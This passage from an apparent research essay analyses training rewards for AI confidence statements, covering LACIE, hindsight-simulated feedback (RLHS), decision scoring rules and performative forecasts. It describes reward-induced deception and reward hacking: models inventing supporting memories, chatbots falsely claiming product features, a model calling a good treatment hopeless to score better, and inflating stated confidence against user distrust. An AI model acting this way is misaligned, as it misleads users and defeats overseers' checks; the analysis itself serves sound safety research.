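LACIE made the model more assertive as well as more cautious. In a hand-labelled sample of 100 responses, the trained model hedged and abstained more on questions it got wrong and gave more details on those it got right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it gave the right month, stated 100% confidence, and added "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this tone off-putting.

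A more serious problem is that the correctness check covers only the extracted answer, not the details supporting it. The original Mistral sometimes supported its answers with invented memories, such as having read about Pearl Harbor at school. If an invented memory makes the listener accept a right answer, that response ranks above a plainer one that the listener rejects. The training could therefore teach a model to persuade listeners with false details.

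The yes-or-no decision also limits what the model can learn about degrees of confidence. If two right responses have acceptance probabilities of 0.70 and 0.99, both are above the cut-off, so they tie and produce no training pair. As with any reward based on a single threshold, the model needs only two ways of speaking, one that gets answers accepted and one that gets them rejected.

*ConfTuner*'s experiments are consistent with this limit. It retrained LACIE on three newer small models and had them state their confidence as percentages. Averaged over five question sets, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.277 without training, 0.239 with LACIE and 0.108 with ConfTuner's own Brier-based loss. The methods ranked in the same order on the other two models. When the models stated their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low" instead, LACIE's AUROC was lower than the untrained model's in two of the three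 cases. But a rival method's developers ran these tests, and the tests measure stated confidence, whereas LACIE trains for a listener's acceptance.

### Graded listeners

Replacing the yes-or-no decision with a graded signal is an obvious remedy, although the choice of scale matters. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model that reasons about which of several images people will prefer. A frozen listener reads the reasoning without the final answer and gives a probability to each image. If q is its probability for the correct image, the reward is

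0.5 · (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 · max(0, q − 0.5),

plus a point for correct formatting. Moving the listener from 70% to 99% on the correct image now earns an extra 0.145. But the listener's term is linear above 0.5, so a model that is 70% sure does best by making the listener completely sure. The method aims at accurate predictions, and it reports higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO, but it gives no reason for honest doubt.

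A listener that rates degrees of confidence would be more suitable. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a model rates how confident a sentence sounds on a scale from 0 to 100, guided by people's ratings of particular phrases. A trainer could apply the Brier score to such a rating, so that "fairly sure" and "certain" earn different rewards.

The listener can also change during training. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) alternates between training a speaker with DPO and updating the listener. The speaker explains a classifier's predictions, so the paper doesn't show whether an adaptive listener would learn to discount a speaker that always sounds sure.

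### Listeners fitted to people

All these methods depend on how closely the listener resembles the people it stands in for. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared models' choices with those of 50 people in an earlier study. Participants saw the beginning of an answer, worded with strong, moderate or weak confidence, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The table shows reliance rates averaged over five subject areas.

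| Wording | People | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 87% | 20% | 93% |
| moderate | 54% | 14% | 93% |
| weak | 9% | 1% | 77% |

Mistral relied on far too few answers, and Phi, a small Microsoft model, hardly distinguished the three kinds of wording. This Mistral is an instruction-trained version with a different prompt from LACIE's listener. LACIE's median cut-off also uses only the order of the responses, so it would correct for a listener that is too strict overall, but not for one that orders them differently from people. Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which wording went with which question, but the mismatches between the models and people are large, and they conclude that none of the models they tested can replace human measurements.

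Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, instead fit the listener to human choices. In their task, a model lists features to look for in a Reddit post, without giving a verdict, and a reader decides whether a person or an AI wrote it. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3% of the time with explanations from existing models. They then trained a small simulator to predict what share of people would call a post AI-written after reading a particular explanation. On new posts, it predicted individual decisions with 71% accuracy.

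The reward for an explanation is 1 + ln q, with a floor of −5, where q is the simulator's probability that a person decides correctly. This turns many yes-or-no decisions into a graded signal. If the model believes there is a 70% chance that a post is AI-written, its expected reward is highest when 70% of readers say so, just as the expected log score is highest for a stated probability of 70%. The reward therefore differs from the stated aim of maximizing correct decisions, because readers would be right 70% of the time if they all said "AI", but only 58% of the time if 70% of them did. Shu and colleagues note that the logarithm penalizes explanations likely to mislead people more heavily than a linear reward would, and they suggest comparing the two.

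They tested the result by randomly assigning 693 new participants to explanations from four training methods. Estimated accuracy was 63.7% (95% interval 60.4–66.8%) when the listener was fitted to people, and 55.1% (50.9–59.2%) when the method was identical except that the listener was fitted to a language model's simulated decisions. With explanations that an AI judge preferred, accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

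This is stronger evidence than LACIE's human test, although it concerns explanations of text rather than the confidence of answers. It also suggests why a simulated listener can be a poor guide. The language model simulating the participant was right 76.4% of the time with the original explanations, while people given such explanations were close to chance. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognize AI-written text, so its decisions were little help in identifying which explanations would help people who couldn't.

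## Can the reward come from how the user's choice turns out?

The rewards in the earlier sections require someone to know the right answer or be able to check it. Many questions people ask a model have no known answer to check against, only a later result, such as whether a repair lasts, a course was worth the fee, or a treatment works. A trainer could wait for that result and base the model's reward on it.

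### Tracing, waiting and luck

Suppose the technician asks about a seal on Monday. The trainer has to find out whether she ordered it, and whether she did so because of the model's answer or because a colleague recommended the same seal. The seal arrives on Thursday. If it is slightly the wrong size, it may hold for two months before it leaks, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Band and colleagues scored readers' forecasts partly to avoid having to trace what happens after each answer.

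Luck adds noise even when the trainer has all the records. Suppose one model's parts work 85% of the time and another's work 80% of the time. With the technician's payoffs, the first model gains her a quarter of a day per order and the second gains her nothing. But the trainer needs about 460 orders from each model for the gap between their observed success rates to be about twice its standard error.

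This kind of luck averages out if it is unrelated to what the model wrote, but it changes which probability the model is rewarded for stating. If one wrong seal in five happens to fit anyway, a seal with a 75% chance of being the right one has an 80% chance of working. The technician should then order at 75%, and a model trained on outcomes would learn to express its confidence that the pump will run, not its confidence that its answer is correct. That is better for her, but an evaluator who compares the stated confidence with an answer key would call the model overconfident.

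### Ratings given in hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the consequences of the user's choice instead of waiting for them. The usual practice is to train a chatbot on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation. Such a rating reflects how the user expects things to turn out, so the chatbot can raise it by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. If the user instead rates the conversation after seeing the simulated result, making her optimistic no longer helps.

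They built three settings: a shop, a restaurant guide and a catalogue of online courses. One round of the shopping task works like this:

1. A program draws a product, such as a television, and three versions of it. Each version has a price and eight features, and each feature is present, absent or "not specified". The chatbot sees the whole list, while the customer sees at most the prices.
2. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some rounds also wants the lowest price. She questions the chatbots of two shops.
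3. She buys one of the three versions or nothing.
4. A simulator tells her whether what she bought meets the requirement.
5. She says which shop served her better, and that preference becomes training data.

Ordinary feedback omits step 4. Llama 3.1 70B served as both the customer and the simulator, and the chatbots being trained were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons, which Liang and colleagues used directly for DPO. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on the comparisons to predict the customer's preference.

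They measured the customer's real benefit separately from her satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable version divided by the price she paid, so the best possible score is 1. The table gives results for Llama 2 in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| When the customer gave feedback | Training method | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
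|---|---|---|---|
| straight after the conversation | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| after the simulated result | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| straight after the conversation | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| after the simulated result | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| after a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something without the feature they needed, and they were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. They would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight raised the average to 0.18, which is still far from 1.

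Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked about features and prices, and read replies the chatbot had generated beforehand. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return it.

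| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the result, people could not tell the two chatbots apart. The difference in benefit is large and statistically clear, but the 200 participants saw only ten scenarios in total, and nobody spent their own money.

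The simulated customers also resembled people unusually well. In another ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in every scenario, and the simulated purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Language models imitated people much less well in the studies of reliance on hedged answers. Shopping with one explicit requirement is easier to imitate because the customer mostly has to believe the chatbot and pick the cheapest suitable version.

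The paper bounds the error that comes from showing the evaluator only part of the future. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the step before it and the evaluator sees N steps, the error in comparing two pieces of advice is at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between them. With γ at 0.9, seeing about 20 steps lowers this limit to roughly a tenth. The bound relies on discounting later steps, so it is less reassuring when a late harm matters as much as an early one.

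### What hindsight teaches about uncertainty

The only uncertainty in these tasks comes from features marked "not specified". In one example, a customer needs a television that can play 3D films, and the 3D capability of the cheapest of the three is marked "not specified". The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told her that all three could play 3D films, and she bought the cheapest. The one trained in hindsight told her that the cheapest one's 3D capability was not specified and recommended the cheaper of the other two.

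That is a useful, honest admission of ignorance, but it is also the simplest case, since the chatbot only had to pass on what its list contained. Nobody asked it for a probability, and Liang and colleagues don't report any measure of calibration. The reward doesn't require a probability either. If the customer would buy the same television after hearing "probably" as after hearing "definitely", her rating would be the same. The training also improved scores on general tests of hallucination (from 0.44 to 0.50 on average in one suite, where immediate feedback gave 0.43), but those tests count false statements and don't measure confidence.

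Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes do little harm to the chatbot's incentives, because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. This seems right for deception, but the mistakes can still harm calibration. Suppose a developer used a model's own beliefs to simulate whether a seal fits. If the model is 90% sure of seals that fit 60% of the time, its simulated pumps will run 90% of the time. Training could then make the model's expressed confidence match its internal confidence while leaving both 30 points too high. Only real results, or a simulator more accurate than the model, would correct the error.

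### The treatment nobody tried

One failure in the paper has a different cause. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Option A had them and cost $950, option B had them and cost $770, and the listing for option C didn't specify. The chatbot trained in hindsight told her that only A met her requirement, so she bought it. By the paper's formula, her benefit was 770/950, or 0.81, compared with 1 for B. Yet in hindsight she had no complaint, because her dishwasher had adjustable racks and she never learned that B had them too.

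People see only the result of the option they chose. In a simulation, the trainer can reveal the result of every option, and Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which the customer receives the full information. That isn't possible with real outcomes, because a patient who takes one treatment can't also report what the other would have done.

Suppose a doctor can give treatment A, which works 10% of the time, or treatment B, which works 60% of the time, and a model knows these figures. The doctor asks the model for both probabilities and gives the treatment with the higher one. The trainer applies the Brier score only to the forecast for that treatment, because the other treatment has no result to compare with.

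If the model is honest, the doctor gives B, and the expected Brier error is 0.6 · 0.4² + 0.4 · 0.6² = 0.24. If the model says that B is hopeless, the doctor gives A, and the honest forecast of 10% for A has an expected error of 0.1 · 0.9² + 0.9 · 0.1² = 0.09. So the model gets a higher reward by lying about B, while the share of patients who recover falls from 60% to 10%. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because every forecast that could be checked against a result was 10% and the treatment worked 10% of the time, which gives an ECE of zero.

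A proper score rewards honesty about a given event, but here the model also influences which event the trainer will observe. An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier error of p(1 − p), which is small when p is close to 0 or 1, so the model steers the doctor towards whatever is most predictable. Sometimes this does no harm. If B worked 95% of the time, its expected error would be 0.0475, and the same reward would favour the better treatment. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) gives an example in which the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes and a worse action leads to a bad outcome for certain, so the Brier score always favours the worse action.

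Economists encountered the problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast what would follow from each available action, and the decision-maker acts on the final forecasts. The market then pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast for the chosen action and cancels bets on the others. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show how the last trader can exploit this. In one example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has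 no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for her accurate correction.

### Choosing at random

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can fix this if the decision-maker's choice follows deterministically from the forecasts. According to Chen and colleagues, a forecaster has no reason to be accurate about actions that nobody tests.

The remedy that Chen and colleagues work out is to test everything occasionally. The decision-maker gives every action some chance, however small, and divides the score by the chance that the action had. If R(a) is the probability of taking action a, the reward is

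(1/R(a)) · S(forecast for a, outcome),

where S is any strictly proper score. The expected reward is then the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, as if the trainer had seen the result of each one. R(a) cancels out, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing it. They also prove that a market can't do without the randomness: if some forecast rules an action out completely, the incentives are no longer strictly proper. With a single forecaster there are exceptions, but only for rare forecasts.

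Suppose the doctor gives the treatment with the higher forecast to 90% of patients and the other to 10%. If each patient's error is divided by the probability of getting the treatment they got, the honest report has an expected error of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If the model falsely calls B hopeless, the error for B rises to 0.6 and the total to 0.69. Without the division, the lie would have a lower expected error than the honest report, 0.141 instead of 0.225, because only 10% of patients would get B and the large error there would add little to the total.

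The drawback is that some patients get the treatment the doctor believes is worse, which here lowers the average recovery rate from 60% to 55%. The doctor could give A to only 1% of patients, but then each of their scores would be multiplied by 100. If A happened to work for one of them, the honest forecast of 10% would receive a penalty of 81, more than the expected penalties for 300 patients on B. Such a reward is correct on average but very noisy, which is awkward because luck already adds noise to training.

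*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a decision-maker who chooses both the score and the rule for acting on reports. It finds that the decision rule that maximizes her own welfare destroys properness, so she can't expect the rule that is best for her to also reward honest reports.

Other work tries to keep the choice deterministic by changing what the forecaster's score depends on. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose mechanisms that score forecasts against proxies. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses two or more forecasters whose scores add up to zero. An easily predictable treatment then helps a forecaster's rival as much as it helps the forecaster, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the doctor toward it. If the decision-maker also picks an action on which the forecasts differ, whenever one exists,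 honest reporting is strictly best and she takes the best action every time. In the treatment example, a second model's forecast of 60% for B would expose the first model's false claim that B was hopeless. The guarantee assumes that the forecasters compete, so a developer would have to prevent two copies of one model from learning to agree on the same lie.

### A share in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead have the expert recommend an action, which the decision-maker takes. The expert then receives a fixed share of the benefit, as a consultant might take shares in the company she advises. For the doctor's model, the reward could be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then 0.6 for recommending B and 0.1 for recommending A, so the model no longer has an incentive to steer the doctor towards A.

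It disappears because the reward no longer depends on how predictable the result is, but the reward doesn't depend on the stated probability either. The model earns 0.6 from treatment B whether it states 60%, 11% or 99%, as long as the doctor still gives B. Hindsight ratings and rewards based on a single user's threshold have the same weakness.

One can get the probability back by selling the shares instead of giving them away. Suppose a whole share pays 1 if the patient recovers, and the doctor offers small slices of one at every price x from 0 to 1. A model that states the probability m buys all the slices priced below m. With z equal to 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, its reward is

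∫₀ᵐ (z − x) dx = m·z − m²/2.

If the treatment's true chance is p, the expected reward is m·p − m²/2, which is highest at m = p, where it equals p²/2. Stating B's true chance of 60% therefore gives an expected reward of 0.18, while switching the doctor to A and stating its true chance of 10% gives 0.005. The model does best by recommending the better treatment and stating its true chance.

Doubling this reward gives 2mz − m², which is the RLCR reward from the earlier sections with recovery in place of a right answer. So adding a point for success to the Brier penalty both encourages accuracy and stops the model from preferring the predictable failure. The share prices replace the users' thresholds from those sections.

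The table compares the rewards for three reports about the two treatments. In the last column, the model honestly reports 10% for A but overstates B.

| Reward | Honest: B 60% | B called hopeless | B overstated: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, treatment given | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| Brier, 10% random choice, no reweighting | −0.225 | −0.141 | −0.306 |
| Brier, 10% random choice, reweighted | −0.33 | −0.69 | −0.42 |
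| Fixed share of recoveries | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Shares sold at every price | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.135 |

Honesty beats both alternatives only in the third and last rows. Of those two methods, random choice with reweighting rewards an honest forecast for every treatment, while selling shares does so only for the treatment that the model recommends.

It also covers only that treatment's expected benefit, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose a cure is worth 1, a partial improvement 0.5 and no change 0. A treatment that cures half the patients and does nothing for the rest has an expected benefit of 0.5. Under any reward that never gives the model a reason to recommend a worse action, the model could describe this gamble as an almost certain partial improvement without lowering its reward. A patient deciding whether to take it would want to know the difference.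 With only two outcomes, such as recovery or no recovery, the expected benefit determines the probability, as in the example above.

All this assumes that the trainer can measure the benefit. The hindsight ratings in the dishwasher case failed to measure it, since the customer was satisfied with a purchase worth 0.81 to her. If her feedback had reflected the formula for real benefit, recommending B would have earned more than hiding it. When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer also require that none of them sell shares short, because an expert who profits when the project fails has a reason to recommend a bad project.

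### When the forecast changes the event

The doctor's forecasts influence the result only through the choice of treatment, but some forecasts affect the event directly. Classical work on scoring rules excludes such forecasts, and according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

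Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. When the published probability is p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

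A forecast is honest here if it is still accurate after publication, so that f(p) = p. That holds for three different forecasts.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecast that scores best is that a run is certain. This is slightly dishonest, since the model has correctly estimated the chance at 94.6%, but the larger problem is that the forecast nearly guarantees the run. Among the three honest forecasts, the Brier score gives the same score to the one that leaves the bank fairly safe and the one that probably ruins it. Rewarding the model for the bank's survival would remove the incentive to cause a run, but not the incentive to be dishonest. It would favour a forecast close to zero, although the chance of a run would still be about 8%.

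The example is contrived, but the problem is general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are situations with a single honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In simulations where the forecast had a simple linear influence on the outcome, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For events with two outcomes, they can design a score that makes the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes then differ enormously from one probability to another. No proper score can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds the same problem for yes-or-no events and constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate within his model.

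Changing the training procedure is more promising than changing the score. The problem arises when training gives the model credit for influencing the event. The trainer can instead hold fixed the chance of a run that the last forecast produced, and find which forecast would have scored best against it. A proper score then favours the accurate forecast, and repeating the step leads to an honest one. In the bank example, a model that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%, so the starting point matters a great deal to the bank's customers. Oesterheld and colleagues still regard this procedure as safer, because the starting point determines which honest forecast the model reaches, rather than the model selecting one to serve a goal.

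When a model is trained on trivia or exam questions, nothing it writes can change the correct answers. But in reinforcement learning on the results of live advice, the model's text helps produce the result that determines its reward. A method such as PPO reinforces whatever text earned the reward, even if it did so partly by changing the event.

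## Can a miscalibrated statement lead people to better decisions?

If the technician distrusts the model and discounts the numbers it states, as in the earlier case where she subtracted ten points, a reward based on her decisions favours an inflated number. The inflated number is inaccurate, but it may lead her to better decisions than an accurate one would.

### How people read confidence

Readers respond to stated doubt, but also to features of the text that have nothing to do with accuracy. In a study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, when participants judged answers by the models' usual explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Most of the information the models had about which answers were right did not reach readers.

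A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with the certainty expressed. Long explanations (medians of 64 to 115 words) made readers more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare nine-word statement. However, the AUROC was no higher for long explanations (0.54) than for bare statements (0.57).

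To simulate a model that hedges honestly, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also picked their own answers, and when they doubted the model's answer, they knew too little to find a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39%. The technician is in a better position because she can check the manual.

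Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) describes a simulated trivia game in which people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". They also relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which claims no particular confidence. The rates were 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", but that gap may be chance, because the reported rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase.

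Whether a hedge is in the first person can also affect how much people rely on wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

Villavicencio and colleagues varied where they displayed a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a single score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

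Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Scoring the steps left agreement unchanged, but people checked less, clicking links on 32% of questions instead of 56% and searching the web on 25% instead of 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The scores came straight from the model, uncorrected for overconfidence, so better scores might have helped more. Still, people seem to have treated a detailed display of uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

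### From 80% to 94%

As a simple model of distrust, suppose a reader halves the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of any probability the text states, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. If the text states 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, she ends up at 2 to 1, or 67%. For her to end up at 80%, the text has to state odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%.

The table shows the expected log score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, first when the trainer scores the stated number and then when the trainer scores the reader's forecast.

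| Stated confidence | Reader's forecast | Score of the number | Score of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | −0.500 | −0.544 |
| 94% | 80% | −0.615 | −0.500 |
| 99% | 91% | −0.929 | −0.555 |

Both scores are proper, and both peak at 80%. But reader-based training scores the reader's forecast, so the model does best by stating 94%, which is higher than its own estimate. Exaggerating further would lower the reward, because at 99% the reader would be too confident.

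The technician's payoffs give the same incentive. If she reads this way, her 80% threshold becomes 94% for the stated number. For a part with a 90% chance of being right, the model's expected payoff is then 0 if it states 90% and 0.5 if it states 95%.

More generally, if a reader multiplies log-odds by k, the text has to state the model's log-odds divided by k. For example, a reader who doubles the log-odds (k = 2) reaches 80% when the text states 67%. Readers who inflate the stated confidence may be the more realistic case for chatbots, since people tend to overestimate chatbots' accuracy, and the reward would then favour understatement.

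### Fitting the number to its users

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested such an adjustment on people. Participants answered 32 two-option questions on one of four subjects: the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's advice on the same slider, and could then move their marker. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants. It was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

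People made poor use of this advice. Among the 246 participants in the first round, those who judged paintings were right 64% of the time on their own and 76% after seeing the advice, which was right about 90% of the time. On average, people moved their markers on only about half the questions.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train small neural networks to predict whether a person would respond to a piece of advice, and by how much. They then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would lead to the best predicted final answers, and found that it made the advice overconfident. They searched among changes that multiply the log-odds by one constant and add another, which include doubling the log-odds, as in the step from 80% to 94%.

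New participants, 50 for each topic, received either the original or the adjusted advice at random. The adjusted advice improved accuracy on nearly all topics. In a repeat with British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. With the data from both countries combined, the effect on accuracy was statistically significant.

Besides discounting advice, people may ignore it unless its stated confidence is clearly higher than their own. In one of the paper's theoretical cases, a person follows advice only if the stated confidence is at least ten points higher. If she is 75% sure of her own answer, and right 75% of the time, she ignores advice given with 80% confidence. She would follow the same advice if it were given with 86% confidence, and would be right more often.

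A further experiment, in which 100 people judged paintings, makes the result less impressive. It included a display that showed the same high confidence for all advice. Accuracy rose by 10 points with the original advice, 13 with the adjusted advice and 11 with the constant display. When Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed for differences in people's initial answers, the constant display did as well as the adjusted one, and both beat the original. The groups had only about 25 people each, but people probably gained by following advice that was better than their own judgement, whether or not the confidence was informative. The technician would not gain in this way, because a constant 95% would lead her to order the rare parts along with the common ones.

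Understatement can help too, at least for teaching. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with a neural network that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only its verdicts.

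Only the first group became better calibrated. The miscalibration part of its Brier error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups hardly changed. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group, with no clear difference between groups, so the first group seems mainly to have learned to be more cautious. Novices began very overconfident, and a network that nearly always reports high confidence gives them no examples of when to be less sure.

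The cautious probabilities were false as statements about the network, but they might have been true as estimates of how sure a skilled person would be, because the network had learned from the corrected probability judgements of skilled annotators. If the display had presented them that way, people might have learned the same lesson from a true statement.

### When calibrated numbers still mislead

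Vodrahalli and colleagues' result is about people who misuse confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that even a rational person may be unable to find the best way to use perfectly calibrated numbers when she also has evidence of her own.

Suppose the technician compares the model's answer with the worn label on the old part. The model states 60% confidence in its answer for one make of pump and 75% for another. The label is a good guide for the first make, but the manufacturer of the second changed some parts without changing the labels, so a match there makes the model's answer slightly less likely to be right. The four cases below are equally common.

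| Model states | Label matches | Actual chance of being right | Days gained by ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 30% | −2.5 |
| 60% | yes | 90% | 0.5 |
| 75% | no | 80% | 0 |
| 75% | yes | 70% | −0.5 |

The best policy is to order when the answer matches the label and the model states 60% rather than 75%, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the label is informative. The model's 60% answers are right 60% of the time and its 75% answers 75% of the time. Answers that match the label are right 80% of the time, and the others 55%.

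No sensible person would adopt that policy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational user who accepts an answer would also accept it if the model's confidence or her own were higher. If the technician orders at 60% with a matching label, she must also order at 75% with a matching label, and she loses the half day in the second case that she gained in the first. No policy of this kind does better than using the manual every time. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many such situations. They can arise even when the model's number is the true probability given everything the model can observe, because the user's confidence may reflect things the model can't observe.

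Their remedy is a condition called human alignment. If both the model's confidence and the user's are at least as high in a second case as in a first, the event must be at least as likely in the second. When this holds, some policy that respects the user's common sense is also the best policy. If the condition fails slightly, so that the event's probability drops by at most α from the first case to the second, outside a small share of cases, their bound on the user's loss is 7α days per decision with the technician's payoffs, or about a third of a day when α is 0.05.

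A model can meet the condition by being calibrated separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the model would need information on whether the label matched, and it would give 30%, 90%, 80% and 70% for the four cases. The technician could then apply her threshold. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also report that, across four tasks with human decision-makers, people made better decisions on tasks where the classifier's confidence was aligned with their own, though the tasks may differ in other ways.

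This remedy is the opposite of Vodrahalli and colleagues' because it makes the number more accurate by including what the user knows, so it doesn't support stating a false one. Its drawback is that the user has to tell the model how confident she is before it answers.

### Two standards of honesty

Whether the model that states 94% is lying depends on what honesty requires. By a literal standard, the statement must be true as worded, so the model must believe 94% and such answers must be right 94% of the time. If honesty is judged by effect instead, the statement must leave the reader with a true belief, so stating 94% is honest if it leaves her 80% confident and 80% is accurate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* similarly describes a displayed probability as both a statement about the model and an intervention on the person who reads it.

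There are good reasons to judge a statement by its effect on readers. Hedging words mean what readers take them to mean, so judging whether "likely" is honest requires knowing how readers understand it. True statements can also mislead. If a model states an accurate 80% and follows it with a hundred words of confident detail, readers may become much more than 80% confident, and someone who checked only the number would miss the problem. A doctor who knows that a patient hears "a small risk" as "no risk" should choose other words, even if the phrase is accurate.

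The case for the literal standard is that a number has a public meaning, so anyone can compare it with the outcomes without knowing who read it or how they interpreted it. Users can also combine the number with other evidence, apply their own thresholds, and decide how far to trust the source.

The freedom to discount a model's stated confidence is worth protecting because a reader's distrust may be justified. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98.5%. A reader who halved the log-odds of that figure would get 89%, which is much closer to the model's actual accuracy. If a model inflated its numbers to cancel her discount without telling her, she would lose that protection and be worse off whenever the model's own estimate was too high.

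A reward for good decisions doesn't guarantee either kind of honesty. In the painting experiment, constant high confidence helped people choose better, but it was false as a statement about many of the answers and gave people no way to tell which ones deserved doubt. The standard of effect asks for true beliefs, and good choices can come from false ones. (The argument so far also assumes that the trainer wants the reader to do well; rewards that conflict with her interests are a separate problem.)

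### More than one reader

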